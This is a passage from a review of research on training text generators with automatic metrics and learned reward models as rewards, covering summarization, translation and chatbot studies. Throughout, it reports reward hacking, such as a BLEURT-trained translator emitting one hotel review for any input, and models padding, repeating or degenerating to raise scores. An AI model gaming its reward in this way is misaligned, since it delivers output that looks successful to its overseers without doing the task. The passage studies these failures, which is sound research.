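| GRPO with language penalty | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO with language penalty | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Either change was enough to reverse the failure. The language penalty corrects the mistake in the reward, but someone has to notice that mistake first. Standardizing each reward separately works without anyone identifying the mistake, but it gives every reward equal influence, even if one is less reliable or less important. Ichihara and colleagues did not collect human ratings.

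The training objective also includes a divergence penalty, but it protects only weakly against this fault because the original model already answered in the wrong language 14.7% of the time. Answers in the right language were only about six times as common as answers in the wrong one. In the three-text example, B was 399 times as common as the broken text.

The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), on Google's family of open translation models, combines five rewards. Two are learned translation metrics, one is the overlap metric chrF, and one is a general reward model. The fifth comes from a language model instructed to mark any words that do not sound like a native speaker's, unless the source text is itself unnatural. This differs from rewarding probability, since an unusual name can be improbable and still sound natural. The training program also applies the penalty to the marked words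 themselves, so they are penalized more than the rest of the translation.

Professional translators marked errors in translations for ten language pairs. The largest TranslateGemma model scored clearly better than the Gemma 3 model it was built on in seven pairs, and about the same in the two pairs into German. It scored worse from Japanese into English because it mistranslated more names, although it made fewer errors of other kinds. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the naturalness reward, because TranslateGemma also had four other rewards and additional supervised training.

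## Learned metrics as rewards

Likelihood terms and fluency rewards are meant to limit the damage from a faulty metric while keeping it in place. Some researchers instead replaced the metric with a model trained to predict how people rate text. These learned metrics matched human judgments more often than ROUGE did, and people preferred the resulting summaries. But the learned metrics also had errors that training could exploit, and these were harder to foresee.

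### A reward from 2,500 rated summaries

ROUGE is better at ranking whole systems than at telling a good summary of an article from a bad one, and a reward has to do the second. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) measured how poorly ROUGE does this, using existing ratings of summaries of 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Each article had five summaries, one by a person and four by programs, and five crowd workers rated each summary.

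The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.29 with ROUGE-1 and 0.27 with ROUGE-L, and BLEU and METEOR did about as badly. Böhm and colleagues counted a summary as good if it had a high average rating and ranked in the top two for its article. Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-L identified as good met both conditions. The four programs included the maximum-likelihood and mixed versions of the 2017 Salesforce summarizer but not the ROUGE-only version, so ROUGE did this badly even without that version's broken text.

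Their replacement uses the language model BERT to turn the article and the summary into vectors, from which a small network computes a score $r$. The network learns from pairs of summaries of the same article. It treats the difference between their scores as a prediction of which one people rated higher:

$$P(y_i\succ y_j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}$$

If one summary scores 1 point higher than another, the predicted chance that it is the better summary is 73%. Training adjusts the network so that these predictions match the ratings. The reward can then be computed without a reference summary. On articles not used in training, its correlation with the ratings was 0.51, and 56% of the summaries it identified as good were good.

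Böhm and colleagues then took Chen and Bansal's summarizer, which selects sentences and rewrites them, and trained its selector on the new reward instead of ROUGE. Three people compared the summaries of 20 articles, rating each summary from 1 to 3 for content, conciseness, grammar and faithfulness to the article.

| Reward | ROUGE-1 | Average rating | Rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 1.75 | 15% of articles |
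| Learned | 39.2 | 2.20 | 75% of articles |

The learned reward clearly led to better summaries, partly because fewer of them contained repetition. But neither reward was used to train the rewriter, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a learned reward keeps text grammatical.

### Rewarding summaries that answer questions

Scialom and colleagues trained the wording of summaries, using question-answering scores as rewards. Their program makes questions from an article by blanking out names in its sentences. A question-answering model then tries to fill each blank using only the summary. One score measures how closely the model's answers match the missing names, and another is the probability the model gives to the right answer.

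Scialom and colleagues checked these scores against the ratings from the 2017 Salesforce experiment, which included the ROUGE-only summaries. The answer probability correlated at 0.33 with readability and 0.31 with relevance, compared with 0.13 and 0.18 for ROUGE-L. They suggest that the score reflects readability to some extent because the question-answering model was trained on normal language and must find the answer in the summary.

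They combined the two question scores with ROUGE-L, first with equal weights and then with weights fitted to the human ratings. The ratings below, on a scale of 1 to 10, come from the evaluation in which summaries from a model trained on ROUGE-L were almost unreadable.

| Training | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| ROUGE-L and questions, equal weights | 5.94 | 6.34 |
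| ROUGE-L and questions, fitted weights | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Fitted weights, with the test articles added | 6.89 | 6.80 |
| Human-written summaries | 7.27 | 7.40 |

For the fifth row, they also trained on the test-set articles, but not on the reference summaries, which the question scores do not need.

The fitted weights reduced ROUGE-L's share of the total weight from a third to less than a quarter, and readability rose by a full point. Both versions gave the likelihood loss a weight of 0.5, so a stronger likelihood term cannot explain the difference. The improvement probably came from ROUGE's smaller share, as Scialom and colleagues argue. The question-based rewards improved relevance, but none of the rewards made the summaries more readable than before reinforcement learning.

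### Choosing the best of N

The most direct comparison between ROUGE and a learned reward comes from OpenAI. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected almost 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained reward models on these comparisons, using a loss equivalent to the pairwise one above.

To compare the rewards without the complications of reinforcement learning, they used best-of-N sampling. A supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote $N$ summaries of a post, and the program kept the one with the highest score. The model itself never changed, so only the scoring differed. A larger $N$ means stronger optimization, and it moves the chosen summaries away from the model's ordinary output by a divergence of

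$$\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

This is 1.2 for $N=8$ and 6.6 for $N=2048$, the largest value they tried.

As $N$ grew in best-of-$N$ sampling, people's preference for the summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than their preference for those chosen by any of three reward models, and it fell much faster after the peak. ROUGE did worse despite the advantage of comparing each sample with a human summary of the same post. At the same average reward, best-of-$N$ and reinforcement learning gave summaries of similar quality, so the result probably also applies to training.

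The reward models' advantage shrank slightly as the summaries improved. On pairs written by the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, ROUGE agreed with the labelers 58% of the time and the larger reward model 71%. On pairs from a model trained on human feedback, ROUGE fell to 50%, which is chance level, and the reward model to 62%. Two labelers agreed on only about 60% of the second set, so those pairs were hard for people too.

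Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizers against an early reward model with weaker and weaker penalties for diverging from the supervised model. As the penalty weakened, the summaries first improved and then got worse, while their predicted quality kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

Tests with artificial summaries revealed errors in the reward models. In 42% of cases, the larger model scored a post's title higher when it appeared twice than when it appeared once. The smaller model usually scored a human summary higher when "What should I do?" was added at the end, even on a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. Many of the other posts in the data ask for advice, so the model had probably learned to associate the question with good summaries.

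With a moderate divergence penalty, however, training on the reward model worked well. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. All the models' summaries scored high on coherence, which included being free of language errors.

### Translators trained on BLEURT

BLEURT, a translation metric, is a BERT model trained first to predict several automatic scores and then tuned on human ratings of translations. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) asked whether using BLEURT as a reward would improve a model's translations or only teach the model to produce meaningless sequences that score well.

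For each source sentence, their translator wrote ten candidates by beam search. If $y^+$ is the candidate with the highest BLEURT score $R$, $y^-$ the one with the lowest, and $s$ the translator's own score for a candidate, the loss is

$$L=\max\Big(0,\ \alpha\big(R(y^+)-R(y^-)\big)-s(y^+)+s(y^-)\Big)$$

The loss pushes the two candidates apart until the gap between the translator's scores is large enough for the gap in BLEURT.

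| Into English from | BLEU before | BLEU after | BLEURT before | BLEURT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.11 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.20 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.202 |

BLEU fell by eight points for translation from Japanese, which would normally suggest much worse translations. Crowd workers compared the BLEURT-trained model's translations with the original model's for 50 sentences per language, using the reference translation as a guide. The next table gives the percentage of sentences for which most workers preferred each model, with the BLEURT-trained model first. The rest were ties.

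| | Adequacy | Fluency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 21 to 19 | 17 to 20 | 23 to 12 |
| Russian | 26 to 19 | 22 to 22 | 25 to 18 |
| Japanese | 26 to 29 | 24 to 22 | 22 to 20 |

Even the largest difference in coverage, for German, is only five or six sentences, which is too few to support Shu and colleagues' claim of a clear improvement in how much of the source is translated. It is more informative that fluency did not collapse. The workers found the Japanese translations about as fluent as before, although their BLEU score had fallen by more than a quarter.

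Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply while BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 to be better than the originals, 10 about the same and 5 worse. Many of the 25 used a word closer in meaning to the reference, such as "latest" instead of "modern" where the reference had "recent". They also found that BLEURT could react strangely to rare words. In one constructed example, changing only a basketball player's surname changed the score considerably.

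### A hotel review for every sentence

Two years later, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, produced the meaningless output that the earlier study had looked for. They used minimum risk training on translation models in six language directions, with a different metric as the reward in each run. When they trained an English-German model on BLEURT, its BLEURT score rose by 15% while its BLEU score fell to zero.

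The translator had learned to ignore its input. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it wrote the same clumsy German hotel review, which praises the location and calls the staff "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful". For another 386, it wrote the same review with one letter capitalized differently. BLEURT compares a translation with the reference but not with the source, and it gave this review high scores even against unrelated references, such as 0.87 against "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

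Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translator's training data, which explains why it could easily produce one. They suspect that BLEURT overrates such text because its own training data came from similar collections.

BARTScore, which scores a translation by the probabilities that a language model assigns, failed in a different way. A German-English translator trained with BARTScore as its reward kept repeating "Mallorca!". Fluency rewards had the same weakness.

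Translation direction helps reconcile the two BLEURT studies, which at first seem to conflict. Shu and colleagues translated only into English, and Yan and colleagues also found BLEURT stable in that direction. The failures they found were in translation from English into German and Chinese.

Training on two other learned metrics, COMET and UniTE, did not collapse in any translation direction. Training on COMET lowered the English-German BLEU score by 15% but raised UniTE scores by about 10%. A version of UniTE that used only the reference also did not collapse, so COMET's use of the source sentence may not explain its stability.

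Adding a likelihood term with a weight of 0.4 to 0.6 prevented the hotel reviews, and so did combining BLEURT with a second metric, either COMET or BERTScore, which matches words by the similarity of their vectors. Yan and colleagues measured repetition across the test set by the entropy of the output sentences, which is $\log_2 3003=11.55$ if all 3,003 outputs differ. The entropy was 6.58 with BLEURT alone, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences, and 11.55 with either combination. They collected no human ratings, so the evidence that the combined rewards improved the translations comes from other metrics, which may share flaws with the reward.

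### Three sources of error

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways a learned reward can come to give bad text high scores.

The first is mistakes in the human labels. Pang and colleagues used Sudoku so that they could control these mistakes exactly. A generator received the beginning of a grid and had to complete it, and a classifier trained on a million labeled grids supplied the reward. They labeled 500 invalid grids as valid, and these were the only grids in the data that ended in 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on held-out data. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid, while a generator trained by maximum likelihood produced 74.7% valid grids. The accuracy test could not have revealed the problem, because only 0.05% of the grids were mislabeled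 and the test data contained the same mistakes, so repeating them counted as correct.

The second is a coincidence in correctly labeled data. Pang and colleagues trained a reward model on Chinese-English translations in which experts had marked the wrong words. The experts had almost never marked an ellipsis as an error, so the reward model learned to treat ellipses as safe. By the end of training, more than three quarters of the translation model's outputs contained one. In another run the same thing happened with the word "conduct", and the translation model produced a sentence saying that a newspaper "has been able to conduct the military information".

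The third is text unlike anything in the reward's training data. One reward measured whether a summary was faithful to a set of articles, but its training data had no summaries shorter than seven tokens. The model trained with this reward wrote summaries of one or two tokens more than 90% of the time. Similarly, BLEURT's training data had very few highly repetitive translations, and on long sentences BLEURT scored repetitive translations slightly higher than others (42.7 vs. 42.3). A German-English translator trained with BLEURT as the reward became more repetitive on such sentences, even with a strong penalty for diverging from the original model. BLEURT is therefore not entirely safe for translation into English either.

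The three errors need different remedies. Checking the labels more carefully would help only with the first. For the third, people have to rate the kinds of text that training produces, and nobody can collect that text in advance. Pang and colleagues warn that collecting new ratings as the generator changes is costly, but they recommend it, and OpenAI had already done so over several rounds. The reward network for picture stories also kept learning during training, but from a fixed set of human stories.

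Overlap metrics are easier to inspect than learned metrics. A reader can work out from ROUGE-L's formula that it ignores gaps between matching words, but could not have predicted the hotel review from a description of BLEURT.

### The same kind of program

Gehrmann argued in 2025 that evaluation metrics and reward models are essentially the same thing, since both give a generated text a score meant to match human judgment. Yet fewer than 10% of the citations in research on either one go to research on the other, and Gehrmann believes that this leads people to repeat known mistakes.

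Two small experiments suggest that specialized metrics can judge some text better than general language models. CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, picked the better of two English-Chinese translations in 86% of difficult cases, compared with 80% for the far larger GPT-4o. It did worse on translations into English. On a test of whether articles supported their summaries, a specialized metric's judgments had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgments, compared with 0.50 for the best general language model.

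The history of BLEURT fits the argument well. Researchers introduced it as a metric and validated it against human ratings, but they discovered its worst flaw only when they used it as a reward. Gehrmann also points out that OpenAI compared its reward models with ROUGE but not with the newer metrics of meaning that already existed. The best-of-N experiment therefore shows that a reward model can beat ROUGE but leaves open whether it can beat a good metric.

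Gehrmann credits metrics that score meaning with greatly reducing reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting the reward's flaws. Readability ratings from Scialom and colleagues support this for summaries. But an English-German translation model trained on such a metric outputs hotel reviews instead of translations, which is at least as bad as anything produced by models trained on ROUGE.

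Böhm and colleagues note that a metric used for evaluation has to rank texts of all qualities from many kinds of system, while a reward mainly has to separate the best outputs from mediocre ones. A reward must also stay accurate as training changes what the generator writes.

Gehrmann is right to recommend that the two fields share methods but keep their programs separate, so that no single score is used both to train a model and to evaluate it. Measured by BLEURT alone, the English-German experiment would have shown a 15% improvement.

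## The same rewards applied to large pretrained models

Most of the summarizers and captioners that began producing unreadable text had been trained almost entirely on examples of their task. Since 2025, several groups have used overlap metrics as rewards for language models pretrained on far more text. Those trained on BLEU still wrote readable answers. Training on ROUGE made answers more generic and repetitive. In 2026, several other rewards for matching or avoiding particular words led to bloated or degenerate output.

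### Comparing outputs within a group

These experiments mostly used GRPO, which compares each output with others for the same prompt. In the public training program that Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documents, a group has eight outputs by default, and output $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes their scale. Two outputs with BLEU scores of 0.10 and 0.12 get the same pair of advantages as two with 0.10 and 0.90. Self-critical training would make a much smaller update for the first pair. GRPO therefore updates as strongly on small differences in a metric as on large ones, even if the small differences have nothing to do with quality.

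The method can also penalize distance from the starting model. If $\pi$ is the current model's probability for a sampled token and $p_0$ the starting model's, the penalty is $\beta$ times

$$\frac{p_0}{\pi}-\log\frac{p_0}{\pi}-1$$

This penalty is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Differentiating it shows that it changes the token's advantage from $A$ to $A-\beta(1-p_0/\pi)$. With $\beta=0.04$, the program's default in early 2025, a token that has become more probable loses at most 0.04, while one that has become a hundred times less probable gains almost 4. The penalty therefore does little to stop a new habit in any single update, but it strongly protects old wording as long as the model still samples it.

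### BLEU and the preferences of chatbot users

Chang and colleagues first checked whether BLEU scores match people's preferences between chatbot answers. They used 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two answers and pick the better one, and had other language models write the references. With five references per prompt, users preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for the longer answer. Two learned reward models, with 8 and 27 billion parameters, matched users' preferences 76.7% and 77.6% of the time, although the paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger one.

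One user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The answer with the higher BLEU score matched the reference's language headings and its figure of 6.1 billion. BLEU can therefore reward correct facts and the requested format when the reference contains them. Its scores matched people's judgments less often on mathematics, where equivalent answers can look very different.

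Like the older correlations, this agreement does not show how BLEU would score ungrammatical sentences, because the answers came from working chatbots, which mostly write grammatically.

### Training on 5,000 hard prompts

Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts, most of them writing tasks, from Tulu 3, a public collection of instructions with answers. People wrote 45.2% of these answers, and language models wrote the rest. The researchers kept the 5,000 prompts on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores and trained the model on them in a single pass with GRPO, using BLEU as the reward.

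Two Qwen models and a Llama model were trained this way. The Llama model had previously been trained on few instructions, so it was first trained on the whole pool by maximum likelihood. GPT-4.1 mini judged the answers on four benchmarks, and the table shows the averages.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
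| Supervised, 1,250 updates | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward, 1,250 updates | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Learned reward, 1,250 updates | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU came close to the learned reward on two of the three models. It beat supervised training on the Qwen models when supervised training made one pass over the data. That pass makes only about 156 updates, because each update uses 32 different prompts, while each BLEU update uses eight answers to each of four prompts. With equal numbers of updates, supervised training did better than BLEU on both Qwen models and about as well on Llama.

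The gains did come from BLEU, since a random reward did not meaningfully improve the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse. In Choshen and colleagues' translation experiment, by contrast, a constant reward had matched BLEU's small gain. The choice of prompts also mattered. In a test with 1,000 prompts, the larger Qwen model scored 45.3 after training on the hardest prompts, 40.7 after training on random ones, and 33.4 after training on the easiest, which was below its starting score.

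That may explain a less favorable result in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained the same Qwen models on 10,000 randomly chosen prompts and averaged their scores on five benchmarks. Training with BLEU as the reward raised the larger model's average from 11.6 to 31.6, but supervised training on the same prompts reached 36.3 and a learned reward reached 37.3. The three methods ranked in the same order for the smaller model.

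### Reading the answers

Chang and colleagues also had two people compare 120 pairs of answers from two versions of the larger Qwen model, one trained on BLEU and the other on the learned reward. The first judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the second in 52.5%. Both judges were co-authors, but they had not designed the task or seen any outputs before, and they did not know which model had written which answer.

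The percentages include ties, so two equally good models would both score above 50%. The second judge preferred the other model outright in 47.5% of pairs, and may have preferred it overall. The sample is too small to show that the models are equally good, and nobody rated fluency separately. But two readers comparing 120 pairs could hardly have missed a fault like the fragments in the Jenson Button summary.

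A count of repeated phrases shows at most a slight problem. The measure averages the repetition of runs of one to four words.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass | 20.1% | 22.6% | 17.4% |
| BLEU reward | 15.5% | 19.5% | 18.9% |
| Learned reward | 13.2% | 15.9% | 16.0% |

All three models repeated themselves more after training on BLEU than after training on the learned reward. For the Qwen models, longer answers may explain this, since longer texts naturally repeat more words. But of the three Llama versions, the one trained on BLEU wrote the shortest answers and still repeated itself most.

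Training also made the Qwen models begin many answers with the same word. After BLEU training, the smaller model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the larger one 27.1%. The versions trained on the learned reward began 70.6% and 35.2% of their answers with "Sure!" instead. Chang and colleagues doubt that "Certainly!" was a way to raise BLEU, because it appears in fewer than 1% of the references. They suggest that GRPO amplified a slight tendency left over from Qwen's pretraining. The Llama models hardly ever used either word.

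Opening with "Certainly!" may also raise the reward indirectly. The starting model sometimes ignored the request. For example, when asked for headlines about renewable energy, it wrote a programming exercise with some Korean in it. An answer that opens with "Certainly!" is probably more likely to do what the user asked, and so to share words with the reference. GRPO would then reinforce the opening word along with the useful ones. Chang and colleagues did not test this.

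### ROUGE and long answers

BLEU was the easier case, as it had been for picture stories. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested ROUGE-L on answers of a paragraph or more.

The researchers started with Qwen models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters that could already follow instructions. Their reward, PrefBERT, is a small network trained on 19,000 rated answers to score new answers against a reference. They compared it with ROUGE-L, BERTScore and a larger reward model that needs no reference. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and four of the researchers rated a sample from the 3-billion-parameter model without knowing which version had written each answer.

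| Training | 1.5B, GPT-4 | 3B, GPT-4 | 3B, people | 3B, repeated word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 4.69% |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 8.59% |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 4.55% |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 4.34% |
| Larger reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 4.18% |
| Supervised | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 8.29% |

GPT-4 rated both models lower after ROUGE training, but people rated the larger one slightly higher. The researchers did not rate answers from the smaller model, whose GPT-4 rating fell more. GPT-4 and people also disagreed about the version trained with the larger reward model. Its answers averaged 710 words, compared with 194 for the starting model, and people disliked the length.

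Training on ROUGE mostly made the model's text dull, though its published answers are grammatical. When asked to categorize three AI technologies, it defined each one but didn't categorize them. In an answer about the Tesla Model 3, it mentioned automatic emergency braking twice. Li and colleagues call such answers generic and sometimes repetitive.

ROUGE may not be the only cause of the repetition, since supervised training on the same references increased repetition almost as much. It is also uncertain how much stronger training on ROUGE would have degraded the larger model's text. The model's average reward rose by only 0.05 during the run, which suggests it had learned little from the metric.

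### Spoken questions

*Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues, 2025) compares overlap rewards on a model that takes speech as input and responds in text. In the main task, the model answers a question about a passage from an audiobook. The table gives results for the two-billion-parameter version.

| Training | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
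|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.74 | 51.26 | 53.01 |
| Supervised | 40.88 | 61.50 | 64.64 |
| BLEU reward | 44.90 | 64.88 | 68.48 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 37.95 | 65.44 | 59.27 |
| METEOR reward | 37.69 | 62.63 | 70.25 |

Training with each reward raised all three metrics above their starting values, unlike METEOR training on picture stories. The question and the recording leave the model much less freedom than picture stories do, and a language model wrote the reference answers, which probably made their wording easier to predict.

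Training with ROUGE-L or METEOR as the reward still left BLEU below the level of supervised training, possibly because of answer length. METEOR favors recall, which encourages longer answers, while the low METEOR score after ROUGE-L training suggests that those answers left words out. Elmakies and colleagues collected no human ratings, so we don't know how readable the answers were.

### Why the text mostly stayed intact

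A strong starting model is the most obvious explanation, and the long-answer study supports it. After training on the same data with the same ROUGE reward, the smaller model's GPT-4 rating fell by 0.59 and the larger model's by 0.22. This evidence is weak, though, because it comes from only two model sizes and one automatic judge. Other factors also matter besides size. Ichihara and colleagues found that the rewards that made Llama stop writing in Chinese improved Qwen's translations.

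Short training probably helped as well. The BLEU-trained models learned from 40,000 samples, eight answers to each of 5,000 prompts. A captioner that samples one caption per picture trains on almost three times as many in a single pass through COCO. If a pretrained model writes a broken but high-scoring answer once in a million samples, it most likely never wrote one during this training, so GRPO had no such answer to reinforce. Chang and colleagues did not report longer runs, and they list training time among the factors they left unexplored.

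The next table shows the larger Qwen model's benchmark average after training on 1,000 hard prompts with references from different sources.

| Source of references | Average |
|---|---|
| Tulu 3, people and language models | 45.3 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

The results depended heavily on which model wrote the references, but that model's strength did not predict them. Llama-3.1-8B, by far the smallest of these models, did about as well as Claude, while Gemini's references brought almost no gain. Length is a more likely reason. Gemini's answers averaged 670 tokens, but the model in training could write at most 512, so it could get closer to the expected length by running into the limit than by finishing its answer. Captioning models had similarly gained from stopping after "with a". Chang and colleagues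 do not report whether this happened with Gemini's references.

Poor references may have contributed to the decline under ROUGE. A third of the long-answer prompts came from a Reddit forum where people answer casually. GPT-4's rating of the smaller ROUGE-trained model fell by 0.95 on these prompts, compared with 0.40 on prompts with references written by a language model. Supervised training also did worst on the Reddit questions.

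Only the speech study varied the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training diverged without a penalty, especially on larger datasets, and was stable at $\beta=0.02$. Higher values lowered the reward. This is good evidence that the penalty stabilized training in that setting, but Elmakies and colleagues do not describe the diverging model's output. Chang and colleagues used Hugging Face's program but do not state their $\beta$, so it is unknown how much the penalty affected their result.

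The experiments therefore isolate the effect of references on benchmark scores and the effect of the penalty on stability, but none measured grammar while changing one factor at a time.

### Bloated and degenerate output in 2026

Jiang and colleagues designed a reward based on keywords that a language model picked from the references. In one version, the score was the share of keywords that appeared in the answer. The model learned to write extremely long answers that included as many keywords as possible, even though a second part of the reward checked properties such as length. The smaller Qwen model's benchmark average was 17.8, slightly below the 18.1 it reached without the keyword reward.

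Their final version compares the keywords in order, including repetitions. If $K_z$ is the list of keywords in the reference and $K_y$ the list in the answer, the score for each main point is

$$\frac{LCS(K_z,K_y)}{\max(|K_z|,|K_y|)}$$

An answer that lists the reference's four keywords twice gets $4/8$, while the simpler reward would have given it a full score. With this change, the average rose to 31.1.

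*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes the same weakness in a model that names the emotions people show. The metric ignored synonyms, so an extra word could match the reference, and it did not lower the score if it only repeated a feeling already named. The model produced long lists of emotion words that were hard to read. The researchers multiplied the reward by a length penalty and tried three forms of it. When the model lists eight words and the reference has four, the strictest form leaves a fifth of the reward, the middle form leaves half, and the mildest leaves two thirds.

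*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to judge answers by writing critiques, and rewarded it according to how well its critiques matched ones written by people. Another language model decided what counted as a match. When the reward was recall, the model wrote far too many critiques. An F-score worked at first, but late in training the model began repeating the same critique.

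Precision should have discouraged this, but it can't if every copy counts as a match. If a model writes one matching critique and one wrong one, its precision is $1/2$, and writing the matching one nine times raises it to $9/10$. BLEU uses clipping to prevent this. The researchers instead told the judging model to check for repeated arguments first.

Rewards from a judging model can also increase repetition when there is no reference text. *Rubric Curriculum RL*, which reported stray tokens in stories, also measured repeated phrases. Training a Qwen model on a checklist of criteria raised its repetition score from 11.51 to 13.58. A different scheme, which compared stories in pairs and changed the training material in stages, lowered the score to 7.52.

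The most severe case came from a reward for avoiding overlap. *CopyShield* (2026) tests ways to stop language models from reproducing copyrighted text. For prompts that ask for a protected passage, the reward combined ROUGE-L with two other measures of copying and was higher for replies with less overlap. After GRPO, none of 200 outputs leaked much of the protected text, but 78% of outputs were degenerate, and nonsense also earns a high reward because it overlaps little with the passage.

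The formula may have made matters worse. It turns the combined overlap, expressed as a number of standard deviations $z$ from the average, into the reward

$$r=\frac{1}{1+e^{1.5(z-3.09)}}$$

A reply with average overlap gets a reward of 0.990, and one with overlap a standard deviation lower gets 0.998. GRPO scales even this tiny difference up to full-sized advantages, so a garbled reply with slightly less overlap can get a larger advantage than a sensible one. The average reward did not improve significantly over 1,500 updates, as one would expect if most replies were already near the maximum.

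This run penalized the model for moving away from its starting point, with $\beta=0.05$, more than twice the value that kept the speech model stable. Either the penalty was too weak to prevent degenerate output, or the model was already producing it after the earlier supervised training. The researchers switched to DPO, which trained on fixed pairs of replies and reduced the share of degenerate outputs to 58%.
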